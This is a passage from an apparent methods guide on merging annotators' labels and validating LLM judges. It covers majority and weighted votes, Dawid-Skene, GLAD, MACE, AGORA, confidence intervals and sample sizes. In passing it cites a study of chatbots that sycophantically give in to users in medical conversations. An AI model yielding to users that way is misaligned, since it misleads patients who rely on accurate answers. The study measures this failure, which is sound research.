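As in the scientific-laws benchmark, the median can settle most splits when the labels have a natural order. With scores of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. The most common score is 2, although three of the five annotators gave a higher one. An even number of ratings needs an extra rule because there are two middle values. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgements of how urgently patients need care, has an unusually explicit one. Five emergency physicians rated each case on four levels, A to D, or on the boundary between two neighbouring levels. A physician could also vote to remove a case, which sometimes left four ratings. If the middle two were B and C, the merged label was the boundary between them. If they were B and the B–C boundary, no label lay halfway between, so the higher of the two on the scale became the reference.

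### Averaging scores

One student's score for an answer can be treated as the answer's real quality plus an error. Averaging several students' scores leaves the quality unchanged and shrinks the error if the students' errors are independent.

Let T be the variance of real quality across answers and E the variance of one student's errors. The reliability of a single rating is the intraclass correlation for one rater, r = T / (T + E), which is also the correlation to expect between two students' scores. Averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k, so the reliability becomes T / (T + E/k). Written in terms of r, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

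reliability of the mean of k ratings = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

| Reliability of one rating (k = 1) | Mean of 3 (k = 3) | Mean of 5 (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The second and third annotators improve reliability more than the fourth and fifth, but if single ratings are very noisy, even five may not be enough. For *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) asked online workers to rate the creativity of drawings, most of them by AI agents. In a pilot with 30 drawings, the reliability of one rating was 0.33, so a mean of three ratings would have a reliability of only 0.60. They wanted at least 0.75, which requires 3(1 − r) / r ratings, rounded up. At r = 0.33 this is 7, but a pilot this small is imprecise, so they used the lower end of their estimate, 0.21, and collected 12. At the pilot's estimate of 0.33, the predicted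 reliability with 12 ratings was 0.85, and the full study reached 0.80.

The formula has the same weakness as the majority calculation. If all the students overrate long answers, their scores correlate partly because of this shared error. The correlation then overstates r, and the formula gives a high reliability for the average of several biased ratings.

The mean is also sensitive to outliers. If two students score an answer 70 and 75 out of 100 and a third types 20 by mistake, the median of 70 is clearly better than the mean of 55. But if the third student gave 20 because only they noticed an invented source, the median discards the most informative rating. When no rating is badly wrong, the mean is more precise. If errors are normally distributed, the median of three ratings has about 35 percent more variance than their mean.

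Neither corrects for annotators who use the scale differently. Suppose a lenient student scores answers 1, 2 and 3 as 8, 7 and 6 out of 10, and a strict student scores answers 4, 5 and 6 as 6, 5 and 4. Answers 3 and 4 appear equally good because both scored 6. Centring subtracts each student's own average, 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so both sets of scores become +1, 0 and −1, and answer 4 now ranks above answer 3.

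Centring helps only if the two students received equally good answers on average. If the strict student received worse answers, centring hides the difference. Random assignment and large batches make such a difference less likely. If every student rates every answer, centring isn't needed to rank the answers, because one student's harshness lowers every mean by the same amount.

Annotators may also differ in how much of the scale they use. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender therefore subtracted each worker's average score and divided by that worker's standard deviation, so that a worker who used only 2, 3 and 4 had as much influence on the ranking as one who used the whole scale. They excluded three workers who had given every drawing the same rating. Adjusted scores show how an item compares with others the same person rated, but not whether it meets a fixed pass mark, and they can't be compared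 directly with a judge's raw scores.

### What discussion adds

Votes and averages give a careless mistake the same weight as a considered judgement, but people who review a disagreement can often tell the two apart. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), annotators marked factual errors in computer-generated basketball reports, and some disagreements arose only because one annotator had not followed the instructions. For example, the instructions classed a wrong day of the week as an error in a name, and counted a score such as "30-20" as two errors if both numbers were wrong. The team resolved these cases by applying the written rule. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer whenever two of three annotators had forgotten the rule.

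Disagreements can also expose unclear instructions. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix software with a visual interface, two reviewers annotated the same 32 agent runs. They often disagreed over whether to mark a step as "not observed" or "unknown", a distinction that better instructions might have settled. The team re-examined 110 differing entries and changed the first reviewer's label in 17. That reviewer may usually have been right, or the review may have favored existing labels.

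Discussion is most useful when annotators explain their reasons. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), three annotators judged a user's satisfaction with a search conversation, then met to explain their labels and seek consensus. Annotators who remained unconvinced could keep their own labels, which reduced the pressure to give in. Because meetings were expensive, the team used them only for ratings of whole conversations. For other ratings, one author read the annotators' written reasons and chose the merged label.

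### What discussion costs

A group that discusses its ratings before deciding may end up with one person's opinion. If three students are each right 80 percent of the time and two always defer to the third, their consensus is also right 80 percent of the time. A majority vote of independent ratings would be right 89.6 percent of the time, so deferring improves on voting only if the person they follow is right more often than that.

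The risk is greatest when members differ in rank. For *STaR-DRO* (2026), two trained annotators independently labelled 650 messages between patients and healthcare staff, and senior investigators then led meetings to settle disagreements. The investigators' experience may well have improved the labels. But an annotator may hesitate to contradict the people in charge of the project, and it is impossible to tell from the final labels how often that happened.

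Annotators can lose their independence without meeting, for instance when they review one another's work. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared two ways of having several people mark objects in aerial or satellite images. In one, they worked separately and a majority vote decided. In the other, one person marked the image and others checked the result in turn. The independent vote produced 3 percent fewer false detections when annotators located objects and 12 percent fewer when they traced the objects' outlines. The paper suggests that some reviewers marked doubtful objects to justify their role.

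It is often better to discuss the instructions first and rate separately afterwards. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), small groups of online workers discussed examples they had disagreed on and wrote guidelines for later annotators. The team added five of these guidelines to a toxic-comment task and six to a word-similarity task. The STaR-DRO team labelled 100 messages together before the two annotators began working alone. This preparation can remove misunderstandings, but it can also spread a mistaken reading to everyone, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy.

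Annotators should also form their own view before they see a machine's. When OpenAI checked a coding benchmark for faulty tasks in 2026, five engineers reviewed each task that an automated analysis had flagged. They made an initial judgement from the task itself before consulting the analysis, and sent disagreements for further review.

### Why agreement has to be measured first

Once annotators have settled on a single label for every item, their agreement is 100 percent, however often they disagreed at first. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how research papers describe their human annotators, therefore reports agreement from before discussion. At least two people read each paper independently, discussed their differences, and called in a third if they couldn't settle them. The initial labels matched in 79.2 percent of cases, with a Krippendorff's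 alpha of 0.585. The consensus labels may well be more accurate, as the team argues, but they don't show how hard the task was.

Agreement is also hard to interpret when annotators revise their labels to reach a target. In *PsyGUARD*, any batch with a Fleiss' kappa below 0.6 went back to the annotators until it passed. Accepted batches had to reach 0.6, so their kappas are weak evidence that the original ratings were consistent. Each batch's kappa before any revision would be better evidence.

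*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of annotation practice, repeats others' advice to publish each annotator's original ratings alongside the merged labels. Readers can then calculate agreement themselves and see how a different merging rule would have changed the result.

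## Statistical models that estimate how reliable each annotator is

A majority vote wastes information when annotators differ in skill. Suppose one annotator labels 90 percent of answers correctly, the other two label 60 percent correctly, and all three err independently. Their majority is right on 79.2 percent of answers, which is worse than using the first annotator's labels alone. The two weaker annotators outvote the stronger one correctly on 3.6 percent of answers (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) and wrongly on 14.4 percent (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4).

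### Weighting votes by log-odds

If the group knows how accurate each student is, it can avoid this loss. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the strong student accepts an answer that the other two reject. If the answer is acceptable, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the answer is not acceptable, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the strong student is right.

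Each annotator with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of their chosen label by p / (1 − p). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to give each annotator the weight

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

and choose the label with the larger total. With natural logarithms, the strong student's weight is 2.20 and each weaker student's is 0.41. Six annotators with 60 percent accuracy would have to agree to outweigh one with 90 percent. An annotator who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the opposite label. If one label is more common, its total also gains the logarithm of how many times more common it is.

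With three annotators and two equally common labels, weighting can help only a little. If all three do better than chance, the weighted vote either always follows the best annotator or always matches the majority. In the example, it follows the strong student and is right on 90 percent of answers. If the other two were each right 80 percent of the time, their combined weight would exceed the strong student's, and the best rule would be an ordinary majority vote, which would be right on 92.8 percent.

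Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, trace the optimal rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). They also point out that the rule is hard to apply in practice, because measuring annotators' accuracy requires items with known correct labels, which researchers often don't have.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the correct labels. In their problem, five anaesthetists had rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

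The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion table, which gives the probability that they choose each label, given the true one. For the chatbot answers, a student's table is determined by two numbers, the share of good answers the student accepts and the share of bad answers they accept. The model also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one annotator's mistakes don't make another's more likely.

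With the true labels in hand, anyone could fill in the tables by counting. With the tables in hand, anyone could work out the most probable true labels. The method has neither, so it alternates between the two calculations. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, describe a version that starts from a majority vote:

1. Take the majority label as the provisional truth for each item.
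2. Calculate how common each true label is, and fill in each annotator's table.
3. For each item and each possible true label, multiply the label's share by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave. Divide by the total to get a probability for each true label.
4. Repeat from step 2, now using these probabilities as fractional counts, until the results stop changing.

Suppose students A, B and C label 20 answers as follows:

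| Answers | A | B | C | Majority | Probability acceptable after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | accept | accept | accept | accept | 100% |
| 13 | accept | accept | reject | accept | 44% |
| 14 to 16 | accept | reject | reject | reject | 0% |
| 17 to 19 | reject | accept | reject | reject | 0% |
| 20 | reject | reject | reject | reject | 0% |

The majority accepts 13 answers and rejects 7, so the shares are 0.65 and 0.35. A and B each accepted all 13 of the provisionally good answers and 3 of the 7 bad ones. C rejected all 7 bad answers and 1 of the 13 good ones. For answer 13, step 3 gives:

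- acceptable: 0.65 × 1 × 1 × 1/13 = 0.050
- not acceptable: 0.35 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1 = 0.064

The probability that answer 13 is acceptable is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.064), or about 44 percent, so one round overturns the two-to-one vote to accept it. This happens because A and B often miss bad answers and could easily both have accepted this one, while C rarely rejects a good answer. The probability falls to 21 percent in the second round and 10 percent in the third, then keeps falling towards zero, and the merged labels end up identical to C's.

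Twenty answers are weak evidence for trusting C so completely, since C may have raised a false alarm on answer 13. The zeros in the tables are also a problem, because no later round can change them. A never rejected a provisionally good answer, so A's estimated probability of making that mistake stays at zero. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping their estimates slightly away from 0 and 1.

Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian's variant assigns each item entirely to its most probable label after every round. In their tests, it ran up to 7.84 times faster than the original, with similar accuracy. In the example, it would reject answer 13 after the first round and then stop.

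### One accuracy, item difficulty and careless annotators

The simplest variant, the one-coin model, gives each annotator a single accuracy, whatever the true label. It needs far fewer estimates, but it can't describe students like A and B, who accept every good answer and miss about half of the bad ones.

GLAD, from 2009, adds the difficulty of each item. For yes-or-no labels,

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

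where easiness is always positive. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 88 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, and 62 percent of the time when the easiness is 0.5. As items get harder, everyone's accuracy approaches 50 percent. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, prefer models from educational testing, the simplest of which subtracts difficulty from ability instead of multiplying. These models allow an item to be so misleading that even good annotators usually get it wrong, which GLAD does not.

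MACE, from 2013, is meant to detect careless work. It assumes that, for each item, an annotator either gives the true label or ignores the item and picks a label by habit, such as always clicking the first option. The model estimates how often each annotator ignores items and which labels they tend to pick when they do.

### Why small panels strain these models

Three annotators are the minimum for estimating full confusion tables from one set of items. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count seven unknowns for three annotators and two labels: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each annotator, and the share of items that are truly positive. The data are the shares of items with each of the eight possible combinations of votes. These shares add up to 1, so only seven are free to vary, which matches the number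 of unknowns.

| Annotators | Unknowns | Free proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With three annotators, there are no spare proportions to test whether the model is right. A fourth annotator provides six, which can be used to check whether errors are independent, though Walter and Irwig warn that this check may miss real violations.

The model fits exactly as well if "acceptable" and "not acceptable" swap places as true labels and the tables change to match, but it then rates every good annotator as bad. Starting the fit from the majority vote usually leads to the sensible solution, because it assumes that annotators are right more often than not.

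Even when the model can be solved, its estimates can be imprecise. Walter and Irwig fitted it to three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The second radiologist's estimated false-negative rate was 36 percent, with a standard error of 17 points, so a rough 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 69 percent. The interval is wide because there were few positive cases. By the model's estimate, only 5.4 percent of the men, about 91, had the thickened lung lining the radiologists were looking for. A validation sample of 100 chatbot answers with 12 bad ones would contain much less information about how often each student misses a bad answer.

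Longer rating scales make this problem worse because they require more estimates. The anaesthetists' four-point scale required 63, 12 for each anaesthetist and three for the shares of the true ratings. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, considered five raters using a five-point scale, whose tables have 125 cells in total. The share of cells with fewer than five observations was 25 percent with 1,600 items and 86 percent with 50.

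Shared mistakes are harder to fix than sparse data. Suppose student A is right 80 percent of the time. B and C learned the task together and always give the same label, which is right 70 percent of the time. A errs independently of them, and each student is equally accurate on both labels. The model fits these votes perfectly by estimating that B and C are 100 percent accurate. A agrees with them on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent of answers, so the model estimates A's accuracy at 62 percent and gives the best student the lowest weight. Real annotators rarely agree so completely, but their shared mistakes bias the estimates in the same direction. In the X-ray study, the second radiologist appeared to be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the other two may have made the same mistakes. The model also treats a legitimate minority view as incompetence, as *Metric-Dependent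 Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found with safety ratings.

Some trusted labels can stabilise the estimates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that process video and sound, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used them to set each annotator's starting table. Its in-house experts had no record on that subset, so it added 50 imaginary correct labels to each diagonal cell of their tables. This is a sensible way to use outside knowledge, but it means the experts' initial reliability is assumed rather than measured.

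### When a majority vote wins in theory

In Gao and Zhou's example, most annotators guess. If the rest are experts who are always right, majority voting becomes reliable as the crowd grows only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the crowd's size. With 100 experts among 10,000 annotators, the majority would be wrong on about 16 percent of items. Given enough items, the Dawid-Skene model can identify the experts because they agree with one another.

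Actively misleading annotators make majority voting less reliable. If good annotators are right 80 percent of the time and all others are always wrong, a condition derived by Singer and colleagues implies that more than 62.5 percent of a large crowd must be good for the majority to be right. A vote that weights annotators by the log-odds of their known accuracies would reverse the bad annotators' labels.

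Majority voting does better than the Dawid-Skene model when annotators have different specialities. In Gao and Zhou's example, half of the annotators are right 80 percent of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. The Dawid-Skene model bases its weights mostly on the common items, so it gives the specialists in rare items almost no influence, even on those items. If 1 percent of items are rare, those specialists have an overall accuracy of about 50.3 percent, and annotators who are guessing decide nearly all the rare items. Majority voting counts every annotator equally, so the specialists keep their influence on the rare items.

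The chatbot group could easily run into this problem. If most answers are about enrolment and a few are about statistics, a student who knows only statistics will look unreliable. Fitting a separate model to each topic would help in principle, but it would leave even fewer answers for each table.

### Comparisons on real labels

No single method is consistently best on real data sets. Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority voting, Dawid-Skene, GLAD, MACE and several item-response models on six data sets with independently established labels. The data sets ranged from 560 sentence pairs with ten labels each to 50,000 images with three each. An item-response model scored best on four of the six, but its lead over the next-best method was small. Modelling which labels annotators confuse helped most on photographs of similar-looking animals, where annotators tend to mistake one particular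 species for another.

Wullschleger and colleagues also checked whether the models could estimate annotators' ability without the correct labels. The estimates closely matched those from models that had the correct labels, except on the data set of 50,000 images. That was the only data set with just three labels per item, the number that many validation studies collect. This doesn't prove that having only three labels caused the mismatch, but a large number of items clearly did not guarantee good estimates.

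The choice of method mattered far more in He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. Online workers sorted 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". Each segment received 20 labels through each of two interfaces, and a biomedical expert supplied the correct labels. The team ran eight merging algorithms, with and without the labels of workers it had removed for poor work, and then added GPT-4's labels as if they came from one more worker. The table gives the accuracy of five of the algorithms with the more advanced interface:

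| Method | All workers | Without removed workers | Without removed workers, plus GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.2% | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| Dawid-Skene | 55.5% | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| One-coin | 51.7% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| GLAD | 63.1% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| MACE | 79.8% | 80.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4 alone scored 83.6 percent, and only the one-coin model and MACE beat that score by combining its labels with the workers' labels. He and colleagues suggest that the one-coin model did well because a simple model works better with a modest amount of data. However, restoring the removed workers' labels lowered its score by 30 points, compared with less than one point for MACE. With the basic interface, the best method without GPT-4 reached only 67.5 percent.

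These workers were very different from a panel of trained students. Most labelled only 20 to 30 percent of segments correctly, and weighting helps most in that situation. A doctoral student who labelled all the segments alone reached 85.9 percent, better than any combination of the workers' labels without GPT-4. For a small validation sample, hiring one careful annotator can therefore be more useful than applying a sophisticated merging method to unreliable labels.

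Simulations tend to favour the models. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated panels of three, five or seven annotators labelled products, and Dawid-Skene beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points. The lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when no annotator was adversarial. But the simulation drew each vote from the annotator's accuracy and left out the confusions that real annotators share. The paper also tested a simpler scheme that gave annotators more weight the more often they agreed with the consensus. With three annotators, its results were identical to those of majority voting, because both good and mediocre annotators tended to reach the maximum weight.

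### AGORA and small evaluation sets

AGORA is a merging method for ordered scores that Ahn published in November 2026. It was designed for panels of automatic judges and for evaluation sets of a few hundred items or fewer. In place of a full confusion table, it puts every item on one scale of quality and describes each judge by a sensitivity and a set of thresholds:

probability of a score of k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sensitivity × quality − threshold for k)))

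For each judge using a five-point scale, the method estimates five numbers, one sensitivity and four thresholds, whereas a confusion table has 25 cells. A sensitive judge's scores rise steeply with quality. The thresholds account for leniency, since a lenient judge gives a 4 for the same quality that a strict judge gives a 3. A judge's influence on the merged score grows roughly with the square of their sensitivity, and the method pushes the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero.

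Ahn tested AGORA on summaries, chatbot replies and translations that people had already rated. Five language models scored the items, and Ahn measured the rank correlation between their merged scores and the human ratings. The 50-item figures are averages over 50 random subsets:

| Method | Summaries: all 1,600 | Summaries: 50 | Replies: all 360 | Replies: 50 | Translations: all 19,725 | Translations: 50 |
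|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

On the full set of summaries, Dawid-Skene matched AGORA, but with 50 items it lost nearly all of its advantage over the plain mean, while AGORA kept most of its own. In another test with 60 random panels of five judges and 50 items, AGORA beat Dawid-Skene in 98 percent of panels on summaries and in every panel on replies.

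The plain mean is a stronger baseline than these results suggest. Across a separate set of 30 random panels, again with 50 items, AGORA averaged 0.518 on summaries against 0.510 for the mean, and 0.718 against 0.715 on replies. Both averaged 0.442 on translations. Dawid-Skene did worse than the mean on all three. AGORA's advantage grew when judges varied more in how well they agreed with the rest of the panel. When Ahn added up to eight judges that scored at random, the mean's correlation on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

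All of these panels consisted of language models, and the human ratings served only to check the results. The sparse-table problem applies equally to people, because it depends only on the numbers of items, raters and possible scores, but the size of AGORA's gains may not carry over. Three students with the same training may be about equally reliable, so a plain mean would lose little. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) points out that overlapping training data can lead several language models to the same wrong verdict. Students may share different mistakes, and they can also tire or change their standards partway through, which AGORA's fixed sensitivities and thresholds don't capture.

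For yes-or-no labels, AGORA also has no fewer parameters to estimate per annotator than a confusion table. AGORA needs one sensitivity and one threshold, and the table also needs two estimates because each of its two rows must add up to 1. Any advantage would have to come from AGORA's other assumptions. The results with five-point scores are therefore weak evidence that AGORA would improve on a majority vote when a few students accept or reject chatbot answers.

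## How many items and annotators an agreement estimate needs

Even with perfect labels, agreement on a small sample can differ substantially from agreement on the whole pool. If the students check 50 chatbot answers and the judge matches their merged label on 40, raw agreement is 80 percent, but another random 50 answers might give 72 or 88 percent. A confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could be, but many papers don't report one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

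### Intervals for raw agreement and kappa

For raw agreement, the Wilson interval is a good default. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. For an observed rate p on n items, and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 40 matches out of 50, the interval runs from 67 to 89 percent. It extends further below the observed 80 percent (13 points) than above it (9 points), because the observed rate varies more from sample to sample when the true rate is 67 percent than when it is 89 percent.

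Kappa has an approximate standard error of

sqrt(po(1 − po) / (n(1 − pe)²))

where po is raw agreement and pe is chance agreement. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times this. With two equally common labels and a kappa of 0.60, po is 0.80 and pe is 0.50, so the standard error is 0.8 divided by the square root of n.

| Items | Interval for 80% raw agreement | Margin for kappa of 0.60 | Interval for kappa |
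|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67–89% | ±0.22 | 0.38–0.82 |
| 100 | 71–87% | ±0.16 | 0.44–0.76 |
| 200 | 74–85% | ±0.11 | 0.49–0.71 |
| 400 | 76–84% | ±0.08 | 0.52–0.68 |
| 980 | 77–82% | ±0.05 | 0.55–0.65 |

With 50 items, the confidence interval for kappa runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Halving its width requires four times as many items.

The formula for kappa's margin is a shortcut that treats chance agreement as known. This makes no difference when the labels are balanced, as here, but can matter a lot when they are not. In the earlier example with 88 acceptable answers and a kappa of 0.05, the shortcut gives a margin of 0.37, while the full large-sample formula gives 0.22. The shortcut is fine for planning, but statistical software should calculate the published interval.

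### Rules of thumb and pass marks

Online sample-size calculators often give 385 items, which is enough for a margin of five percentage points on a share near 50 percent. If raw agreement is around 80 percent, about 250 items achieve the same margin. With balanced labels, the margin on kappa is twice the margin on raw agreement, because the formula for kappa divides by 1 − 0.50. At 80 percent raw agreement, 385 items therefore give a margin of 0.08 on kappa, and 250 give 0.10.

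Labelling 30 items, another common suggestion, gives a margin of about 0.29. Labelling 10 percent of the pool means labelling the same 30 items if the pool has 300, but 500 items if it has 5,000. Labelling 500 items gives a margin of 0.07. Drawing 100 items from a pool of 500 gives a margin about 10 percent smaller than drawing them from an unlimited pool. With a pool of 5,000, the margin is only about 1 percent smaller.

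Some minimums are meant for a different purpose. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 items to report statistics and at least 15 human labels to correct a judge's scores. With 15 items the margin on kappa would be roughly 0.40, so 15 is a floor for the statistical methods, not a sensible target. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator, recommends at least 100 items because judges that pass with 300 usually also pass with about 100.

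A group that wants to show that kappa exceeds a pass mark should choose its number of items for that test. Suppose the pass mark is 0.60, the labels are balanced, and the group wants an 80 percent chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. If the judge's true kappa is 0.80, about 83 items are enough. If it is 0.70, the group needs about 370, and if it is 0.65, about 1,530.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to users in medical conversations, used a published formula for kappa to plan its sample. It aimed for 480 items to test whether the judge's average kappa with two human raters exceeded 0.60. The judge's kappa with the raters' reconciled labels was 0.866.

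Those 480 items came from only ten medical questions, 48 for each, so the judge's errors on items from the same question may be correlated. If that correlation were just 0.05, the 480 items would give about as much information as 143 independent ones (480 / (1 + 47 × 0.05)). The team allowed for this clustering in its plan, but most sample-size rules, including the table above, assume independent items.

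### When the label of interest is rare

Suppose 6 percent of the chatbot's answers contain a dangerous error, and the group mainly wants to know how many of these the judge catches. A random sample of 100 answers will contain about six such answers, but could easily contain anywhere from 2 to 11.

Say the sample contains exactly six, and the judge flags five of them along with five harmless answers. The results look quite different depending on what the group calculates:

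| Measure | Result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94 of 100 | 88–97% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 5 of 94 | 2–12% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.30–0.89 |
| Dangerous answers caught | 5 of 6 | 44–97% |

Raw agreement is high and fairly precise because 94 of the answers are harmless. But six dangerous answers are too few to distinguish a judge that misses more than half of such answers from one that misses almost none. Even if the judge had caught all six, the interval for the share it catches would have reached down to 61 percent.

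To measure a detection rate of about 80 percent to within ten percentage points, the group needs about 62 dangerous answers, which means labelling about 1,030 randomly chosen answers. Stratified sampling can supply the same number with much less labelling if the pool contains enough dangerous answers. In *Why LLMs Give In*, fewer than 1 percent of responses to two of the medical questions were sycophantic, so the team took every one it could find and still fell slightly short of its target.

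### Small samples and the bootstrap

The simplest 95 percent interval for a rate p measured on n items is p ± 1.96 × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed, so it can be misleading for small samples. If the judge matches the human reference on all 20 items, for example, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, even though 20 items can't rule out errors on others. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84 to 100 percent.

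If the true agreement rate is 95 percent, 36 percent of samples of 20 will show perfect agreement. The simple 95 percent interval misses the true rate in these samples and a few others, so it contains the true rate in only 64 percent of samples. The Wilson interval contains it in 92 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found the same weakness in simulations of small AI evaluations, even when the simple interval allowed for clustered questions. It recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, which start from a prior assumption about the rate and update it with the data. For 20 matches out of 20 and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the Bayesian interval starts at 84 percent, as the Wilson interval does.

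Many researchers use the bootstrap for kappa and other measures, because it needs no special formula. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Draw n items at random from the n items in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each item's human reference and judge label together.
2. Calculate kappa on the new set.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
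4. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent.

The spread of the resampled kappas estimates how much kappa would vary across new samples from the pool. *Why LLMs Give In* resampled whole medical questions to account for clustering, but with only ten questions, the interval may be unreliable.

The bootstrap can't make up for items that the sample lacks. If the judge matched the reference on all 20 items, it matches in every resample, so the bootstrap interval also runs from 100 to 100 percent. About 13 percent of resamples from the earlier table would contain neither of the two answers that both the judge and the students rejected. After running simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 items, and many of the validation samples people use them for are that small.

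### Estimating an intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation between the judge and the human reference. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues (*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, 2025) worked out how many annotated items are enough to estimate this correlation within a given tolerance. Their model treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the text, an effect of the rater and random noise. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 0.10, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 5 percent, and the method gives a number of items that keeps the risk below that level.

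The method uses a Chernoff bound, an upper limit on the probability that the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. This limit shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so lowering the risk takes relatively few extra items. In the standard bound for a normally distributed estimate, cutting the risk from 5 to 1 percent takes 44 percent more items, while halving the tolerance takes four times as many. Such bounds are also conservative, and at a 5 percent risk the standard one requires about 1.9 times as many items as the usual normal approximation.

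Under that approximation, when the judge and the human reference have the same average and spread, the standard error of the intraclass correlation is about (1 − r²)/√n, where r is the true correlation and n is the number of items. If r is 0.6, a margin of error of 0.10 requires about 160 items and a margin of 0.05 about 630. If r is 0.8, these numbers fall to about 50 and 200.

Unell and colleagues state that their bound assumes normally distributed scores, a sample large enough for the estimate to be nearly normal, and a correlation not close to 1. Near 1, the estimate can fall much further than it can rise, so its distribution is skewed. Scores on a five-point scale are not normally distributed, and with a small sample the estimate may not be either. The bound is therefore least dependable for small studies, where a guarantee would be most useful.

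*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method that tries to estimate agreement better from 5 to 50 annotated items. Several other language models first score the whole pool, which is cheap. The method then draws 20 random candidate samples and calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models in each. People label the sample where this agreement is closest to that in the whole pool. The method assumes that a sample typical of how the models agree with the judge will also be typical of how people agree with it.

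In tests with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, the method's error was on average 18.7 percent smaller than with random selection, and it needed 32.5 percent fewer annotations to be equally accurate. In the paper's medical example, 25 annotations were as accurate as 50 random ones, which saved $1,041.67 at five minutes per annotation and $500 an hour.

However, a research group draws only one sample, and *Metric Match* came closer than random selection to the true value in just 53.8 percent of single trials. With 50 items, it came closer in 46.5 to 52.8 percent of trials, depending on the measure. Its lower average error probably comes from avoiding the worst samples. The items it selects are not a simple random sample, so the intervals described above don't apply to them.

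The number of human labels needed also depends on whether the goal is to check the judge or to estimate the average human rating with the judge's help. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a sample-size formula for the second goal. The formula requires a pilot study to estimate how much of the variation in human ratings the judge's scores predict. If the pilot estimate is too high, the main study will collect too few human labels.

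### More items or more annotators

A group with money for 300 ratings could have one student label each of 300 answers, or three students label the same 100. If the aim is an average over all answers, and errors are independent, the variance of that average is

I/N + E/(N × K)

where N is the number of items, K is the number of ratings per item, I is the variance between items and E is the variance between ratings of the same item. With a fixed budget, N × K doesn't change, so the second term stays the same while the first shrinks as N grows. One rating per item is therefore best. If I and E are both 1, 300 items with one rating each have a variance of 0.0067, and 100 items with three ratings each have twice that.

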